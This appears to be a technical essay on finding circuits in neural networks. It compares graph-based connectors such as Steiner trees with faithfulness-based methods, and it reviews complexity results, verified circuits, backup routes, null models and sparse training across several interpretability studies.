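The underlying problem is that a connector needs only one incoming edge to include a hidden unit. This suits an OR gate, a unit that is on whenever at least one of its inputs is on, but not an AND gate such as h. One could require any solution containing an AND gate to include all the gate's incoming edges. In the integer program of Nikankin and colleagues, this would take one extra condition per edge. But it requires knowing which units are AND gates, and the graph doesn't contain that information.

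Some units matter because they suppress others. Let h now compute max(0, x − s), where s copies another input z, and let h feed o. The output is 1 when x is on and z is off, and 0 when both are on. The smallest connector for x and o leaves out s, so it outputs 1 instead of 0 when both inputs are on. Making z a terminal solves this, since the tree must then include the route from z through s to h.

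Attribution scores can miss the suppressing unit too. If z is off in every example, s outputs zero, so replacing its output with zero changes nothing and the edge from s to h scores zero. If z is on in every example, that edge scores −1, but the edge from x scores zero because the output is 0 with or without it. Only a mixture of examples gives both edges a nonzero score. Suppression also occurs in real models. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) list inhibition among the confirmed steps in GPT-2 Small's circuit for the names task in *Skill Path*.

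Every edge in a path can matter even when the path's start has no effect on its end. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) discusses this problem under the name non-transitivity. Suppose h = x + 2, and o is 1 whenever h is above zero. With x at 1, removing x changes h from 3 to 2, and removing h changes o from 1 to 0, but removing x leaves o at 1. Edge costs based on each signal's share of a unit's input would rate the edge from x as fairly strong, because x supplies a third of h. Attribution scores avoid this mistake by giving the edge a score of zero, but a tree with x as a terminal would still include it.

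### Strong edges that make no difference

Suppose o = c + p − q, where p and q both equal 5x. The two routes from x to the output cancel, so the output always equals c. When x = 1, the routes contribute +5 and −5, and removing any one of their four edges changes the output by 5. If an edge's length is 1 divided by the size of its score, each of these edges has length 0.2, while the edge from c has length 1 when c = 1. The four shortest edges in the network therefore have no effect on the output as a group.

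The optimal connector for x, c and o includes the edge from c and only one of the two routes from x. If that route goes through p, the connector outputs 6 when x and c are both 1, whereas the full network outputs 1.

Scoring x as a whole input handles this case. Setting x to zero leaves the output unchanged, so x would have a prize of zero in a prize-collecting version, and the solution would leave it out. This works because both routes start at the same unit. If the signals that cancel start at different units, someone has to think to test those units together, and 1,000 units form almost 500,000 pairs.

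Whether the effects of removing two inputs add up depends on what the receiving unit does. When both inputs of an AND gate are on, removing one lowers the output by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1, not 2. With an OR gate, removing one changes nothing and removing both lowers the output by 1. The separate effects add up only if the unit adds its inputs and the sum stays in the range where the unit passes it on unchanged.

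*Skill Path* addresses this problem in GPT-2 Small by splitting the output of a block of neurons into the parts it would compute from each incoming signal alone, plus a compensation term for the remainder. These terms add up to the exact output, but the paths the method then searches for don't run through the compensation terms. If we split the AND gate above in the same way, both separate parts are 0 and the compensation term is the entire output.

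### Telling AND from OR in a trained model

Ablation can work in two directions. Noising starts from a normal run and overwrites one signal with its value from a corrupted text. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores one signal to its normal value. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) shows how the results differ for a unit with two inputs. If the unit is an AND gate, noising either input switches it off, so both inputs show an effect. Denoising just one has no effect, because the other is still off. If the unit is an OR gate, denoising either input switches it on, but noising just one has no effect, because the other is still on.

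Most methods for finding circuits use noising, so they tend to miss inputs to OR gates. Conmy and colleagues tested this on a one-layer transformer in which two attention heads feed the gate 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y). None of their three methods identified both heads.

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues run a circuit-finding method once with noising and once with denoising, then compare the selected edges. They classify an edge as AND if only noising selects it, as OR if only denoising selects it, and as ADDER (an independent contribution to a sum) if both do. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) applies the same rule to language models that undergo further training.

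Their toy example has four inputs. A1 and A2 feed an AND gate, B1; A3 and A4 feed an OR gate, B2; and C adds the outputs of B1 and B2. The smallest circuit that reproduces C's value when all inputs are on has five edges, because it needs both edges into B1 but only one of the two into B2. A Steiner tree connecting A1, A3 and C has four edges and leaves out A2, so B1 stays off and C is 1 instead of 2. A connector therefore does about as well as a small faithful circuit at OR gates, but worse at AND gates and addition.

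Chen and colleagues checked the AND, OR and ADDER labels in GPT-2 Small by removing one or two edges into the same unit. Removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one OR edge did little. Removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. In the names task, AND gates usually joined heads with different functions, and OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function.

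Using both directions also made the circuits more complete, in that removing them hurt performance on all three tasks more than removing circuits with the same number of edges found by noising alone. Results also varied less between runs. For 1,000-edge circuits on the names task, two runs of a method called Edge Pruning differed on about 90 more edges, on average, with noising alone than with both directions. Faithfulness stayed about the same.

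The labels depend on the chosen cutoffs. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, some ADDER edges will look like AND edges, so the researchers kept the two circuits the same size. The scheme also has no category for XOR gates, which are on when exactly one of two inputs is on. Switching off one input of an XOR gate can raise or lower its output, depending on the other input.

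These results offer some support for adding costs, because Chen and colleagues found that ADDER gates contributed considerably more to the output than AND or OR gates. If that holds for other tasks, an additive objective may estimate the largest effects roughly correctly, with most of its error in the interactions.

### The choice of terminals

A connector exists for any set of terminals in a connected graph, so finding one is not evidence that those terminals matter. For example, the unused input in He and colleagues' two-task network can be a terminal in a connector even though the network doesn't use it.

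A partial safeguard is to compute connectors for other inputs, including some that can't be relevant. If their objective values are just as low, a low value is uninformative. Prize-collecting versions can drop an input, but if the prizes are attribution scores, the scores already indicate which inputs matter, and the tree adds only the route.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual methods also assume that a single mechanism handles the whole task, because they return one circuit for a set of examples. Suppose a model processes half the prompts through unit p and the other half through unit q, and each unit's edges score 10 on its own half and 0 on the other. Every edge then has an average score of 5 over all the prompts. A tree that joins one input to the output will pass through only one of these units and fail on half the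 prompts.

Prompts taken from real text also involve abilities other than the one being studied. To isolate that ability, *Skill Path* extracts circuits from each prompt and from two altered versions that lack it, then keeps the paths that tend to appear only for the original. Removing these paths, between 325 and 622 depending on the ability, changed the model's answer on almost every prompt, while removing 500 random paths had much less effect. This test shows that the selected paths are needed for the behaviour but not that they are enough, since they do not reproduce the output by themselves.

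### Requiring the subgraph to reproduce the behaviour

Making faithfulness part of the objective handles all these examples. The goal is then to find the smallest subgraph that gives the same output as the full network. This subgraph must include x2 in the AND example, must include the suppressing unit if some test inputs activate it, and can leave out x and both its routes in the cancellation example.

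Connection then adds little. A unit with no route to the output can't affect the result, so the smallest faithful circuit never contains one.

If the subgraph must be faithful, the problem no longer depends on the graph alone. One can check whether edges join two terminals without knowing what any unit computes, but to check faithfulness one has to run the circuit. The methods for Steiner trees also lose their justification. Dreyfus–Wagner, for example, builds an optimal tree from smaller optimal trees, but two pieces of a circuit that are useless separately may work together, as the inputs of an AND gate do.

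In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study how hard the new problem is. Their networks are multilayer perceptrons, with layers of neurons like those in the small network and outputs rounded to 0 or 1. The central problem is to find a sufficient circuit for a network M, an input x and a limit u, meaning a set C of at most u neurons such that C(x) = M(x) when all other neurons are removed. The circuit has to match the network on known inputs in the local version of the problem, and on every possible input in the global version.

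The local version is already NP-hard with one input and one output, where a Steiner tree is just a shortest path and easy to find. The proof starts from the clique problem, which asks whether a graph contains k nodes that all share edges with one another. Adolfi and colleagues turn the graph into a network with four layers:

- The input switches on a neuron for every node of the graph.
- Every edge of the graph also has a neuron, which is an AND gate on the neurons for its two ends.
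- The output is 1 only if at least k(k − 1)/2 edge neurons are on.

The circuit can have at most k + k(k − 1)/2 + 2 neurons. That leaves room for only k node neurons, which can switch on enough edge neurons only if the k nodes form a clique. For k = 3, a valid circuit has eight neurons and corresponds to a triangle in the graph. The shortest path from input to output has four neurons, but its edge neuron receives only one of the two signals it needs, so the output is 0.

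The table lists the main results.

| Problem | Known inputs | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ablation: at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching: at most k neurons whose values from one input carry over its output to other inputs | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Necessary circuit: at most k neurons that share a member with every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
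| Robustness: whether the output survives the removal of any k neurons from a given set | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Quasi-minimal sufficient circuit | Polynomial time | Open |
| Neurons that respond to every input in one group and to none in another | Polynomial time | Open |

The class coNP, the counterpart of NP, contains the problems where one can quickly check a proof that the answer is no. Σ₂ᵖ contains questions of the form "is there a circuit that works for every input?" Even checking a proposed circuit can be hard, because a network with 50 on–off inputs has about 10^15 possible inputs. Most researchers think Σ₂ᵖ is larger than NP. One can translate an NP-complete problem into a logic formula of manageable size and give it to a standard solver, but this probably can't be done for a Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem.

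Adolfi and colleagues think this gap between the local and global versions partly explains why some circuits look faithful on test examples but fail elsewhere.

Keeping the circuit small doesn't remove the difficulty either. The Steiner tree problem is fixed-parameter tractable, meaning that the running time is exponential only in the number of terminals, so it can be solved in a large graph with few terminals. Finding a sufficient circuit is W[1]-hard even when the number of layers, the numbers of inputs and outputs, the largest weight and the size of the circuit are all small. W[1]-hardness is the usual evidence that a problem has no fixed-parameter tractable algorithm. The obvious method tries every set of neurons of the chosen size, and there are about 3 × 10^41 ways to choose 20 neurons from 1,000.

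These results assume that P ≠ NP or that W[1] is larger than the class of fixed-parameter tractable problems. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis disproves neither assumption, although that hypothesis used to be one reason to believe the second.

Approximation helps less here than it does for Steiner trees. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can approximate the smallest sufficient circuit arbitrarily closely, or the smallest necessary circuit within any fixed ratio. The proofs do not rule out a fixed ratio for sufficient circuits, but none is known, whereas Steiner trees can be approximated within a ratio of 1.39.

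The tractable cases have weaker requirements. A quasi-minimal circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it. If the neurons are removed one at a time, in any order, some removal must turn a working circuit into a broken one, because the full network gives the right output and the empty one doesn't. The circuit just before that removal is quasi-minimal, and binary search finds it in about ten runs for 1,000 neurons. It may still contain hundreds of neurons that do nothing.

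Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular methods succeed because they find circuits of this weaker kind. One such method, by Conmy and colleagues, removes one component at a time as long as the network's behaviour hardly changes.

Testing robustness is also practical for a small set of candidate neurons. Ablating every combination of 15 neurons takes at most 32,768 runs on one input and would reveal backup routes that single ablations miss.

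All the hardness results concern the worst case, and their proofs use networks built to encode logic puzzles, unlike the networks people train. Adolfi and colleagues argue that experiments so far give little sign that real networks are easier. That seems right for current methods, but the question isn't settled. The Steiner tree problem is also NP-hard, yet solvers found exact answers for nearly all of the 40,000 random problems that Ahmed and colleagues tried.

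### Circuits with provable guarantees

Hadad and colleagues replace tests on sample inputs with proofs. They use a verifier, a program that can prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for every input in a region. To compare a circuit with its network, they join the two into one network with a shared input and run the verifier to see if it can prove that the outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. A greedy search starts from the full network and removes units one at a time, each only if the proof still succeeds without it.

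They tested the method on image networks for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photos (CIFAR-10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and runway images from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The units were neurons in the MNIST network and filters in the others, where each filter detects one pattern across an image. The table compares the method with the same search using only sample inputs. "Robust" means that the circuit agreed with the network throughout a small region around the samples. Each figure covers 100 circuits.

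| Images | Units, samples only | Robust, samples only | Units, with proof | Robust, with proof | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 100% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 100% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 100% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 100% | 3 minutes |

The searches with samples took less than a second, but on every dataset, more than half of the circuits they found failed for some nearby input. So agreement on samples was poor evidence of agreement even on inputs very close to them. Circuits with the stronger guarantee were only slightly larger, by at most about three units on average.

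A separate experiment varied the values given to the units outside the circuit. Depending on the dataset, 38 to 58% of circuits found with those units set to zero stayed faithful across the whole range of values, as did 33 to 63% of circuits found with them set to average values. The verified circuits were similar in size and always stayed faithful, but took between 3 and 90 minutes to find.

Hadad and colleagues also distinguish four senses in which a faithful circuit can be minimal. In their example, the final output is the XOR of the outputs of six units, which compute x2, x1, x1, x1 XOR x2, x1 XOR x2, and 0. The final output therefore always equals x2.

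| Sense of "minimal" | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one unit breaks the circuit | Units 1 to 5 |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one unit breaks it | Units 1, 2 and 3 |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of units breaks it | Units 2 and 4 |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer units | Unit 1 |

Units 2 and 3 cancel, so removing either one alone breaks the three-unit circuit, but removing both does not. A search that removes one unit at a time can therefore get stuck. In another of their examples, the output is v1 − v2 + v3, and all three units equal the input when it is between 0 and 1. The search can't remove any unit, although v3 alone is enough. A Steiner tree from the input to the output would use just one of the three units. If every edge has the same weight, the tree could go through any of them. The trees through v1 and v3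 are faithful, but the one through v2 gives an output with the wrong sign.

The search can't get stuck if adding units to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Connection has this property because adding edges never separates terminals. Faithfulness has it under the stronger guarantee that the circuit matches the network whatever values the remaining units take within their normal range, because adding a unit then only fixes one of those values. The proof also assumes that any mixture of values from different inputs could arise from a single input. The example with v1 and v2 violates this demanding assumption because the two are always equal, so no single input can make one 0 and the other 1.

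Hadad and colleagues approach the smallest circuit by looking for blocking sets, which are groups of units that no faithful circuit can leave out entirely. Under the same property, the smallest set that contains at least one unit from every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit. Finding this set is equivalent to the set cover problem, so it is NP-hard, but solvers often work well on it. Using only blocking sets of up to three units gives a lower bound on the circuit's size, and some circuits from the greedy search were exactly that size.

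Verification doesn't yet scale to language models. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that does, but it guarantees something different, that the circuit stays the same when someone adds, removes or replaces a few of the examples used to find it. The method runs an existing circuit-finding algorithm on 1,000 random subsets of the examples and keeps only the units or edges that the algorithm selects in nearly all of them. In the paper's standard setting for images, each subset leaves out about 60% of the examples, and the guarantee covers a single change. With enough examples, it can cover up to 59 changes, but by the paper's formula each subset must then leave out about 99% of the examples.

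On GPT-2 Small, the certified circuit for the names task kept 12.9% of the edges, compared with 30% for the ordinary method, and both circuits gave the right answer every time. For completing the year in a sentence about a war, the certified circuit kept 1% of the edges, compared with 4% for the ordinary method.

The results on images are harder to interpret. Anani and colleagues tested one circuit for each of 100 types of object, using only images of that type, and measured how often the circuit named the object correctly. On a set of difficult images, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full network 7%. A circuit could score 100% on this test by giving the same answer for every image. The certified circuits also can't be reproducing what the network does on these images, because they are usually right and the network is nearly always wrong.

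The guarantee doesn't cover connectivity either. In language models, the method keeps or removes each edge separately, so it can keep a stable edge while removing every edge that feeds into it.

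## Whether a smaller or tighter subgraph explains better

Someone who prefers the smaller of two subgraphs may believe that it is easier to read, more likely to be the mechanism the network uses, or the only good answer. Each belief needs its own evidence. The first gains support if people can use the subgraph to predict what the network will do on new inputs, and the second if ablations in the full network have the effects the subgraph implies. The third is harder to support, because repeated searches would have to find the same subgraph even when the search objective favors different ones.

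### Reading and checking a small circuit

Small circuits are easier to check. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, notes that a circuit with 13 edges has 78 pairs of edges and 8,192 subsets, so a computer can test them all. A circuit with 400 edges has 79,800 pairs and 2^400 subsets, which is too many to test every subset and rule out that a smaller part of the circuit would suffice.

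A small circuit can also help a reader predict a model's mistakes. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. One extracted circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. A unit detects opening brackets, an attention head averages that signal over the text so far, and a second head makes the model output two brackets if the average is high enough. Because the circuit uses an average, the researchers predicted that a very long nested list would dilute the signal and the model would close it with only one bracket. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than a preference test, such as the one in which students chose Steiner summaries of recommendations,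 because the prediction could have failed.

The number of edges is still a crude measure of readability. The simplified bracket circuit has four edges. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a circuit with only three for the names task in GPT-2 Small. It runs from the input to the first block of neurons, then to one attention head in a late layer, and then to the output. With everything else set to zero, it ranks the right name above the wrong one in 86.7% of cases. But it treats the first block's 3,072 neurons as one node, while each node of the bracket circuit is a single neuron or channel. So the three-edge circuit shows where a signal goes but almost nothing about how the model picks the name.

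Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability". Their account of the bracket circuit also leaves out 59 other components, which have 1,217 edges to the rest of the network.

### Tests of six published circuits

If small circuits are real mechanisms, they should pass strict tests. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, devised three:

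- **Equivalence:** on a random example, the circuit and the full model are about equally likely to get the better score.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the score of the remaining network on an example has no statistical relation to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit matters more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers had added for comparison.

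They applied the tests to two circuits that programmers had built into models on purpose and four that researchers had discovered in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Choosing the right name | Fail | Fail | Fail |
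| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that failed every test were the only ones from GPT-2 Small, and the others came from toy models. Removing about 20% of the edges in the names circuit and 50% of those in the years circuit did not reduce faithfulness.

Both circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many edges as the whole model, so they captured something real. But their boundaries were wrong, since they contained unnecessary edges and the network outside them still held information about the task. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no problem, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one.

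Testing edges one at a time can't prove that a circuit is minimal, because sometimes two edges can be removed together although neither can be removed alone, as in the XOR example of Hadad and colleagues. Senthil Kumar avoided this problem by first retraining models so that a behaviour needs fewer edges. This produced 19 circuits small enough that every subset could be tested. Eleven contained no smaller faithful circuit, and seven had one to three edges too many. In the remaining circuit, the method had kept 12 edges when three were enough.

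Even these tiny circuits don't fit an additive objective. Senthil Kumar removed each pair of edges in turn in 48 circuits and compared the damage with the sum of the damage from removing each edge alone. The two amounts differed for at least one pair in every circuit.

### Backup routes

A tree has exactly one route between any two of its units, so it has to leave out backup routes. Suppose units p and q both copy an input x, and the output is on if at least one of them is on. The tree that runs from x through p to the output is sufficient for the behaviour, since it reproduces the network's output for every value of x, but it isn't necessary. If p is removed from the full network, q still turns the output on whenever x is on, which anyone who took the tree for the mechanism would not expect.

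The names task has such backups. In the circuit that researchers worked out by hand, three heads copy the right name to the output, and eight others mostly take over if someone removes those three. Senthil Kumar's reduced circuit for this task kept all three main heads but dropped three of the eight backups. A likely reason is that the method scores edges while the main heads are working, when the backups do little.

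The three-edge circuit is an even clearer reason for caution. Its edges form a single path, so if the model did the task through this path, removing one edge would do as much damage as removing all three. Chen and colleagues tested this in the full model. Removing any one edge left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%, which is worse than guessing between the two names. Because the second removal did further damage, these edges must also matter to routes outside the path.

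One could require a connector to keep its terminals joined even if some nodes or edges fail, which graph theorists study as survivable network design. If each input of the small network needs two routes to the output that share no hidden unit, the only solution is the whole network, with all eight edges. Even then, a spare route may not be able to replace the one that fails. When all inputs are 1, c contributes 7 to the output through h2 and only 1 through h1, so h1 could not replace h2.

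Whether a subgraph should include backup routes depends on its purpose. It can leave them out if it only needs to show one way the model can produce an answer, but an engineer who plans to disable a behaviour by removing part of the model needs to know every route.

### Different circuits for one task

If the smallest circuit were the only good one, independent searches should all find it, so Chen and colleagues tried to make their searches find different circuits. Their method gives each edge a switch and trains the switches to select a circuit that preserves the behaviour, uses few edges, and leaves the rest of the network unable to do the task. After it finds one circuit, it starts again with a penalty for reusing the same edges.

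For the names task in GPT-2 Small, this produced two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each ranks the right name above the wrong one every time when all other edges are set to zero, yet they share only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges found in either circuit. On the other tasks, two such circuits shared between 5.1% and 11% of their edges. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model has many mechanisms for one task, all of them active in normal use, unlike backup mechanisms.

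The first part of that conclusion is well supported, at least if preferring the right name is the only requirement, but the second part is less certain. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, but accuracy drops to 46%. Either the second circuit can't work without the 96 shared edges, or the rest of the network outweighs its effect. Neither fits well with two separate mechanisms working in parallel.

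The circuits also overlap more than one would guess from the percentages. The two real circuits share about twice as many edges as two random sets of the same sizes, which would have about 46 in common if drawn from the model's roughly 32,500 edges. Twenty circuits for the names task had 11 edges in common despite the penalty, while twenty random sets of that size would almost never share even one. Those 11 edges alone gave an accuracy above 90%, and they include the three-edge circuit.

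The three edges seem to form a core, though not an indispensable one. When Chen and colleagues banned them, their search found no circuit for the whole task with an accuracy above 80%. But when they split the prompts by the order in which the names appear, it found sparse circuits that worked well for each order without those edges.

Circuits also agree more when they have to reproduce more of the model's behaviour. In tests with another search method, circuits for the names task that only had to get the answer right overlapped by as little as 6.4%, while those that had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word overlapped by at least 34%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the extra agreement comes from edges that have little to do with the task, but the stricter requirement still leaves an analyst fewer circuits to choose from.

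They also prove, under some assumptions about how signals add up, that a large network should have many faithful circuits with little overlap. The main idea is that subsets of edges vastly outnumber the distinct results they can produce. Suppose 20 edges each add between 0 and 1 to an output. They have about a million subsets, but every total lies between 0 and 20. Rounded to the nearest 0.001, the totals take only about 20,000 values, so on average about 50 subsets share each value. This weakens the case for taking the smallest faithful circuit as the real mechanism, because the smallest of so many candidates may be one whose omissions happen to cancel out on the test examples.

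A task can also have several circuits because the model handles different examples in different ways. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests this with 32 variants of four tasks. The variants change the wording, difficulty or subject matter but not the problem to solve. The researchers paired the variants, found a circuit for each one, and tried it on the other variant in the pair. Of 136 pairs, counted separately for each model, both circuits carried over in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

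The differences could be large. In one task, a prompt lists which object is in which box and then asks about one box. A circuit found with questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on such questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

Making a circuit smaller doesn't separate such mechanisms. The researchers extracted a single circuit from Llama-3.1 8B using an equal mix of box and addition problems. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, at least as good as circuits found for each task separately, so an analyst who didn't know about the mixture would have seen one compact, faithful circuit. The separate circuits failed on each other's task, with scores of −0.17 and 0.12. About 28% of the mixed circuit's edges appeared in both separate circuits, 70% in just one, and 2% in neither.

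### Hubs and null models

Minimising the Wiener index favours hubs because they shorten many distances at once. A hub belongs in an explanation if the chosen inputs can affect the output only through it. But a unit can also be a hub because the model uses it for most tasks. Removing either kind of hub stops the behaviour. Removing the second kind also stops most other behaviours, and its presence in a connector reveals little about the task being explained.

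Many important units in language models seem to be of this general kind. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and school science questions, in five models. For each example, they selected the 10% of units with the highest attribution scores, then kept those that recurred in at least half of a task's examples.

When the units were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than removing another task's circuit. With a second scoring method, the gap was 5.4 points. The circuits overlapped heavily, mainly because they contained the same blocks of neurons. In Llama-3.2 3B, such blocks are about 4% of the units but made up as much as 41% of a circuit.

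Circuits of single neurons were specific to their tasks, but the neurons that recurred across examples made up only about 4% of a typical example's circuit, compared with 89% for heads and blocks. The choice of units therefore affects whether a hub looks general-purpose or specialised.

The architecture of GPT-2 Small makes some units central. Its coarse graph has an edge between every pair of units except heads in the same layer, so each block of neurons has an edge to or from all 157 other units, and each head has one to or from 146. These edges are the same before training, so a block at the centre of a connector is not evidence about what the model has learned unless the edge lengths come from the trained model.

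Neuroscientists have dealt with similar problems for two decades, and the 2026 position paper *A Path Already Walked* recommends their main safeguard, the matched null model. This is a set of randomised graphs that keep the basic features of the real one, such as its layers, density and number of edges at each node. A pattern counts as a finding only if it is stronger in the real graph than in the randomised ones.

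One example is the rich club, a group of hubs with unusually many edges among themselves. Let Φ(k) be the share of possible edges that are present among nodes with more than k neighbours. The relevant measure is

Φ(k) / Φ_rand(k),

where Φ_rand(k) is the average share in the randomised graphs. High-degree nodes will share many edges in almost any graph, so only a ratio above 1 indicates a rich club.

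The paper also recommends that researchers state in advance what the nodes and edges are, which prompts define the graph, how they treat negative effects, and which behaviour the graph should predict. This is reasonable, since each choice can change the result. A measure fails the paper's test if it predicts the results of new ablations no better than a count of components does. The paper reports no experiments on transformers, so it is still unknown which graph measures would pass.

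For a Wiener connector with lengths based on attribution scores, a suitable null test would be to repeatedly shuffle the scores among edges that join the same two layers, recomputing the connector each time. If the same hub keeps appearing, it is there because of the wiring. If it appears only with the real scores, the next step is to remove it from the network and measure the effect on the chosen task and on unrelated ones.

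### What shape alone can explain

Philosophers of science call an explanation topological when the shape of a network accounts for a fact by itself. A standard example is eighteenth-century Königsberg, where seven bridges connected four areas of land and nobody could find a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. Leonhard Euler explained that, except at the start and end of such a walk, a walker who enters an area by one bridge must leave by another, so at most two areas can have an odd number of bridges. All four areas of Königsberg had an odd number, which explains why the walk was impossible without any further details about the bridges or the walkers.

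Facts of this kind hold for neural networks too. If every path from an input to the output runs through one unit, fixing that unit's value removes the input's influence, whatever the weights and other inputs are. The best argument for studying the graph in its own right is that no finite number of ablation experiments could establish anything so general.

However, the argument works only for missing paths. A unit can't affect another if no path connects the first to the second, but it may also have no effect when paths exist, for example if they cancel each other out. A connector consists of existing paths, so it can't provide this kind of explanation on its own.

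Transformers have few useful gaps in their connections. One is that no edge leads backward in the text, so a word can't affect how a language model processes earlier words. But in the coarse graph of GPT-2 Small, a direct edge connects input to output, so no head or block lies on every path between them.

Models with mostly zero weights have many more missing connections between units. Gao and colleagues describe a circuit that closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. Its four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. A reader can list everything that could directly affect those components, which would be impractical for four neurons in an ordinary model.

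### Small subsets of a simulated fly brain

Biologists now have nearly complete maps of the neurons and connections in a fruit fly's nervous system, but these maps don't show which neurons are enough for a given behaviour. *ApproxBrain* (Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues, 2026) studied that question in computer simulations based on the maps, so its results may not hold for living flies.

In one simulation of 4,604 neurons, stimulating a single command neuron produces a walking rhythm in 144 motor neurons. Earlier researchers had reduced this network to the command neuron, the motor neurons and three others, or 148 in total. Mahdavi and colleagues tested the small circuit with 32 new random settings of the simulation, and it produced an adequate rhythm every time. Removing any one of the three extra neurons made it fail every time.

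Each of the three neurons has a partner of the same type on the other side of the body. Replacing any one of them with its partner also made the circuit fail in all 32 cases, so a neuron's type alone did not show whether it would work in the circuit. Adding 73 random neurons made almost no difference.

This is a strong result for a small subset, but it depends on how much loss of rhythm is permitted and how rhythm is measured. Doubling the permitted loss allowed at least two other circuits of 148 or 149 neurons to qualify. Apart from the command and motor neurons, the best circuits under two different measures of rhythm contained 11 neurons in total and shared only three.

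The researchers also tested the input and output neurons alone. In a simulation of the complete nervous system, with 176,422 neurons, the 18,752 sensory and motor neurons failed in every run, losing about 75% of the motor response. Adding 93 well-chosen neurons reduced the loss to 46%, just within a generous limit of 50%. Adding eight times as many neurons at random did no better, on average, than adding none.

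In a simulation of part of the nerve cord, the search discarded all 2,416 neurons that it was allowed to remove. But the 72 input and output neurons reproduced 95% of the response by themselves, so there was no intermediate circuit to find. In an earlier version without inhibitory connections, the search did no better than removing the same number of neurons at random.

These searches didn't minimise edge costs or distances, so they don't directly test Steiner trees or Wiener connectors. The same baseline would still be useful for a neural network. GPT-2 Small already has a direct edge from input to output, so a connector should have to reproduce the behaviour much better than that edge does alone.

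### Training networks to have small circuits

A behaviour is more likely to have a small circuit if training encourages small circuits. After each training step, Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights in each part of the model to zero, which left about one weight in 1,000 in their sparsest models. For each of 20 simple coding tasks, they then looked for the smallest circuit that could do the task to a fixed standard while all other units were held at their average values.

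The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing a circuit from its model severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. A later study of such models, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights each had an understandable role, far more than in ordinary models.

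Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable systems. The team worked out only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with a translation between the two at every layer. Changing the sparse model's unit for the type of quotation mark then changed the ordinary model's choice as expected, but they describe these results as preliminary.

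Senthil Kumar's method is cheaper because it starts from an existing model. Each round has four steps:

1. Score the remaining edges and remove the weakest, up to 30% of them.
2. Train a small set of additional weights until the reduced circuit gives nearly the same outputs as the original model.
3. Check accuracy on the task and the model's ability to predict other text, allowing a loss of 5 percentage points in accuracy and a 5% increase in prediction error.
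4. If either check fails, undo the round and try a smaller cut.

Across four tasks and eight models, the final circuits were smaller than those from a standard method in 30 of 32 cases. The standard circuits had about eight times as many edges on average. Running the same search without retraining gave larger circuits in 29 cases, which shows that most of the reduction in size came from retraining the model. The smallest circuits had three edges, so size no longer rules out a faithful tree for some retrained models.

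The retrained model chose the same answer as the original in about 96.5% of test examples, and its error measure on unrelated text rose by about 9%. For the names task in GPT-2 Small, the reduced circuit has 24 heads, 17 of which also appear in the circuit researchers worked out by hand. A circuit of similar accuracy from the original model has 61 heads and includes 25 of the 26 in the hand-found circuit. The reduced circuit has proportionally fewer unexplained heads, but it leaves out more of the known mechanism.

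In the published account of the names task, one group of heads carries a signal that steers later heads away from the repeated name. If the account is right, swapping this signal between two prompts should flip the answer. In one experiment, the swap flipped the answer in 93% of cases for the reduced, retrained circuit, but in only 64.5% for the original model. The account therefore fits the retrained circuit better than the original model it was meant to explain.
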